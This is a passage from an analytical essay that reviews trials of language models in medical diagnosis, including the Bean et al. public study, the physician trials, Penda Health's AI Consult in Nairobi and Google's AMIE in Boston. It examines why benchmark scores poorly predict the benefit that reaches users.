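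Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' combined list.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers) or a control group. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and they mostly used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave each scenario directly to each model 60 times.

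| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right action when given the scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of responses. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of about 47% if the model users succeeded about a third of the time. Participants chose the right action 43.0% of the time overall, and using a model made no significant difference. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

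On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario and 69% of the time in conversation with participants. About a third of the participants' final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

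The 95% may make the overall drop look somewhat too large. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched, so a model that listed several conditions had more chances than a participant who listed one. This difference doesn't explain why the control group, marked by the same rule, did better than the people with a model.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never gave the location, severity or frequency of the pain. Two people described the same brain haemorrhage scenario to GPT-4o in similar words, reporting a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care and the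 other to lie down in a dark room.

The models also made mistakes. Two gave too much weight to a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. In another conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line to someone in the UK. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the answers could be.

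### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues then tested whether exam questions would have predicted these results. They picked 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios and compared each model's accuracy on them with its users' accuracy on the scenarios. Some models scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario that fewer than 20% of their users got right. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, so exam scores did not predict which scenarios users would find difficult either.

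In the other check, GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations with the three models. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and chose the right action 57.3% of the time. Their results also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right action or none did.

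A simulation that overestimates users' accuracy can still be useful if it shows which scenarios are harder. For the choice of action, simulated users' accuracy was only a weak guide to this. When it was 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real users' accuracy was only 2 to 3 points higher on average. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on ten scenarios per model, but they are a reason for caution about the simulated patients in benchmarks such as CRAFT-MD and *Hx2Dx*.

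The scenarios in this trial were vignettes, and the participants weren't ill. They had to read about a pain, decide which details mattered and repeat them to a model. Someone with gallstones can feel where it hurts and might describe the pain more fully, but being frightened and in pain might also make their description less clear. The trial shows that a model's score on a vignette can poorly predict how well people do with the same vignette and model, but it doesn't measure how often real patients make mistakes.

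The three models are also old. They date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model. Newer models are better at gathering information, at least from the simulated patients in KlinikeBench. Better questions from the model could reduce the first of the two losses but would do less about the second, because a participant who has heard several answers still has to choose the right one.

### When doctors use the model

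Access to GPT-4 hardly changed doctors' scores in the trial by Goh and colleagues, even though doctors should be better than the public at describing a case and judging the reply. The researchers gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six of the private Berner cases. They randomly assigned half of the physicians to use ChatGPT Plus, which ran GPT-4, alongside their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to +8, so a large benefit is unlikely. The physicians with GPT-4 weren't significantly faster either.

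GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so most of these physicians would have scored higher by submitting its answers instead of their own. But the researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds and always included the complete vignette, so a doctor who typed in a short question would not have received the same answers. The physicians were not given this prompt, and 14 of the 50 had used a language model at most once before.

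*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better way of working with the model would help physicians. The trial kept the same six cases and scoring scheme but gave GPT-4 detailed standing instructions. The physician and GPT-4 each assessed the case, and GPT-4 then produced a table of where they agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. One group of 27 physicians saw GPT-4's assessment before giving their own, while the other group of 43 answered first and could then revise.

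The physicians scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when it went second. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the model's assessment. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than either group's final score. The new arrangement had therefore closed most of the gap between the physicians and the model, although physicians working with the model showed no sign of doing better than the model alone. Nobody in this trial used ordinary ChatGPT, so the evidence that the arrangement made the difference comes from a comparison with the earlier trial, which had different physicians and graders.

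The order of answering also affected the model. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the model had. A model that gives a second opinion after seeing the physician's answer may therefore partly repeat it. If so, the model's score when it works alone is a poor measure of the advice the physician receives.

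Training doctors to use the model may also help. In a trial in Pakistan, 58 physicians completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI tools and recognise their mistakes. According to LUMS, a university in Lahore, those who then used GPT-4o scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who used conventional online resources scored 43%. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, apparently a preprint on the same trial, gives its dates as December 2024 to May 2025. The 28-point gain is far larger than the 2 points that Goh and colleagues found, but both groups had the training, so the trial can't show how much the training contributed. The physicians in Pakistan also scored much lower without the model than those in Goh and colleagues' study, which left more room for improvement.

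In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), students who used a model were more accurate than either students with conventional resources or the model alone. They also took longer, at 505 seconds per case compared with 287 for students with conventional resources.

MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a trial with a less encouraging result. The trial, ALLIANCE, tested Prof. Valmed, a commercial language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use. It randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to use Prof. Valmed or their usual methods on three written cases from published reports instead of real patients. The physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases with the software and 35.0% without it. They were faster with the software,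 taking 94 seconds per case instead of 206.

ALLIANCE also shows why a trial needs a separate control group. The accuracy of the physicians with Prof. Valmed rose from 22% before they consulted it to 33% afterward. Without the control group, that rise would have looked like a benefit of the software. The same problem affects the 82% in the trial by Everett and colleagues, because some of those physicians might have improved their answers on a second look anyway. Confidence in the Prof. Valmed group also rose, from 39% to 57%, and was still far above the group's accuracy.

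### How much of the model's advantage reaches the user

Suppose people score *d* without a model, the model scores *m* alone, and people with the model score *t*. The share of the model's advantage that reaches its users is

(*t* − *d*) / (*m* − *d*)

This measure is 0 if the model makes no difference and 1 if users do as well as the model alone. The table shows its values for the trials above, using the estimate of 47% for the control group in the trial by Bean and colleagues.

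| Trial | Model alone (*m*) | With the model (*t*) | Without it (*d*) | Share reaching users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues, naming a condition | 95% | At most 34.5% | About 47% | Below 0 |
| Goh and colleagues | 92% | 76% | 74% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, model second | 87% | 82% | 75% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 87% | 85% | 75% | 83% |
| ALLIANCE | 33.3% | 33.3% | 35.0% | No advantage to pass on |

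These shares are imprecise, especially the 11%, because the results of the trial by Goh and colleagues are also compatible with no benefit or with one several times as large. But the two trials with the Berner cases used the same six vignettes and versions of the same model that scored about the same alone, and doctors gained 2 points in one trial and 7 to 10 in the other. A vignette benchmark estimates *m* and a physician baseline estimates *d*, but neither measures the share that reaches users.

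A low score can be more informative than a high one. Prof. Valmed was no more accurate than the physicians on the ALLIANCE cases, so its lack of benefit to them is unsurprising. But a tool with the same average accuracy as its users can still help if it makes different mistakes and they can tell when it is right.

### Primary care in Nairobi

All these trials used written cases. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a model in live care at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. Some of the clinicians had access to a tool called AI Consult.

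AI Consult sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the clinician can ignore, and red opens a warning that the clinician must read before continuing. In one example, a red warning led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. The clinician always makes the final decision.

Independent physicians reviewed the notes for errors. The first two columns below are the published results, and the last two follow from them.

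| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits needed to avoid one | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% | 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% | 48% |

These improvements are useful, and the clinics see enough patients for them to add up. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. But more than a quarter of visits with the tool still had a diagnostic error, and nearly half had a treatment error.

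The effect on patients is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, a study would need about 24,000 patients in each group, more than this one had in either group. Many people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so even a valuable tool might barely change this measure. Patient safety reports included no cases in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

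Some of the fall in errors may also reflect better notes. In the two American studies with actors, scores based on physicians' notes were about 10 points lower than scores based on the actors' reports, which suggests that doctors don't record everything they do. AI Consult prompts clinicians for missing details as they write. The largest reduction in errors was in history-taking, where an unrecorded answer is easiest to mistake for a question that was never asked. The reviewers couldn't always tell whether a clinician had started asking more questions or only recording more of the answers.

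The study was also limited because several of its researchers worked for Penda and others for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, and because the clinicians knew whether they had the tool. The reviewing physicians came from outside, but these are still good reasons to want an independent trial.

### A Boston clinic and Google's AMIE

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients directly about their health. The version they tested ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a primary care practice in Boston chatted with AMIE by text, up to five days before they saw a clinician. AMIE asked about their symptoms, checked its summary with them and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician received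 the transcript and a summary.

A physician watched each conversation and could stop it if the patient was distressed or at risk, but none of the 100 conversations had to be stopped. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% of conversations needing to be stopped, which would be a lot for a system with thousands of users.

Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis in the medical record. AMIE had listed it in 90% of cases, and in its top three in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know the source of each answer found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the overall quality of their lists of diagnoses, or in the safety and appropriateness of their management plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

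In earlier tests with patient actors, AMIE had matched primary care doctors and in some respects done better. Its diagnostic ability therefore seems to have carried over to real patients, which is encouraging after the results with the public in the UK. Two likely reasons are that AMIE leads the interview and that these patients were describing their own symptoms.

But the patients were a selected group. The clinic's triage staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study accepted only people who had a single main complaint, spoke English as their primary language and had a computer. It excluded mental health problems and known pregnancy. The clinicians had also read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnoses, so the two sets of diagnoses weren't independent, and AMIE may have influenced the final diagnosis in the record. The study had no comparison group without AMIE, so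 it can't show whether AMIE improved care. Most clinicians found the transcript useful, but this is a much weaker result than a reduction in errors would be.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen the benefit

Systems with high scores on written cases have improved some measures of care. The clearest example is Penda, where errors fell but there was no detectable difference in how patients felt. Someone who knew only that GPT-4o did well on vignettes might have guessed the direction of that result, but its size would have been very hard to predict.

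Several of these studies used GPT-4o, so their results can be roughly compared. Members of the public who used it were worse at naming a relevant condition than those who used a search engine or their own knowledge. Trained physicians in Pakistan scored 28 points higher on written cases when they used it, and clinicians in Nairobi who used it made diagnostic errors in a smaller share of visits, by about 6 percentage points. The measures and model versions may differ, but a single vignette score could not have predicted a loss in one setting and gains of such different sizes in the others.

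It isn't obvious which vignette score to use as the predictor. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time on the British scenarios, got 66.4% of the KlinikeBench cases right and solved 49.3% of the difficult cases in SDBench. None of these tests resembles GPT-4o's task at Penda, which was to spot mistakes in a clinician's notes and interrupt only when a mistake mattered.

The history of AI Consult suggests that the design of the tool mattered at least as much. In the first version, from 2024, clinicians had to click a button for advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. The second version ran automatically, but early tests produced so many red warnings about incomplete histories that Penda had to relax the rules. During the study, the benefit grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool.

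A model may also add little when clinicians already know the right treatment but don't give it. The practitioners in Bihar who recommended rehydration salts in an interview but left them out in the clinic would gain little from a model that also recommended them. A warning that they had to read before finishing the prescription might help more. At Penda, the share of visits that began with a red signal fell from 45% to 35% over the study in the group with the tool, which suggests that clinicians had changed their habits and no longer needed a warning in some visits.

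Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly. It judged speed more important than the slower reasoning models' advantage on difficult questions, since a late warning might arrive after the clinician had already explained the treatment to the patient. A vignette benchmark with no time limit would have given the slower models higher scores for accuracy that these clinicians could not have used.
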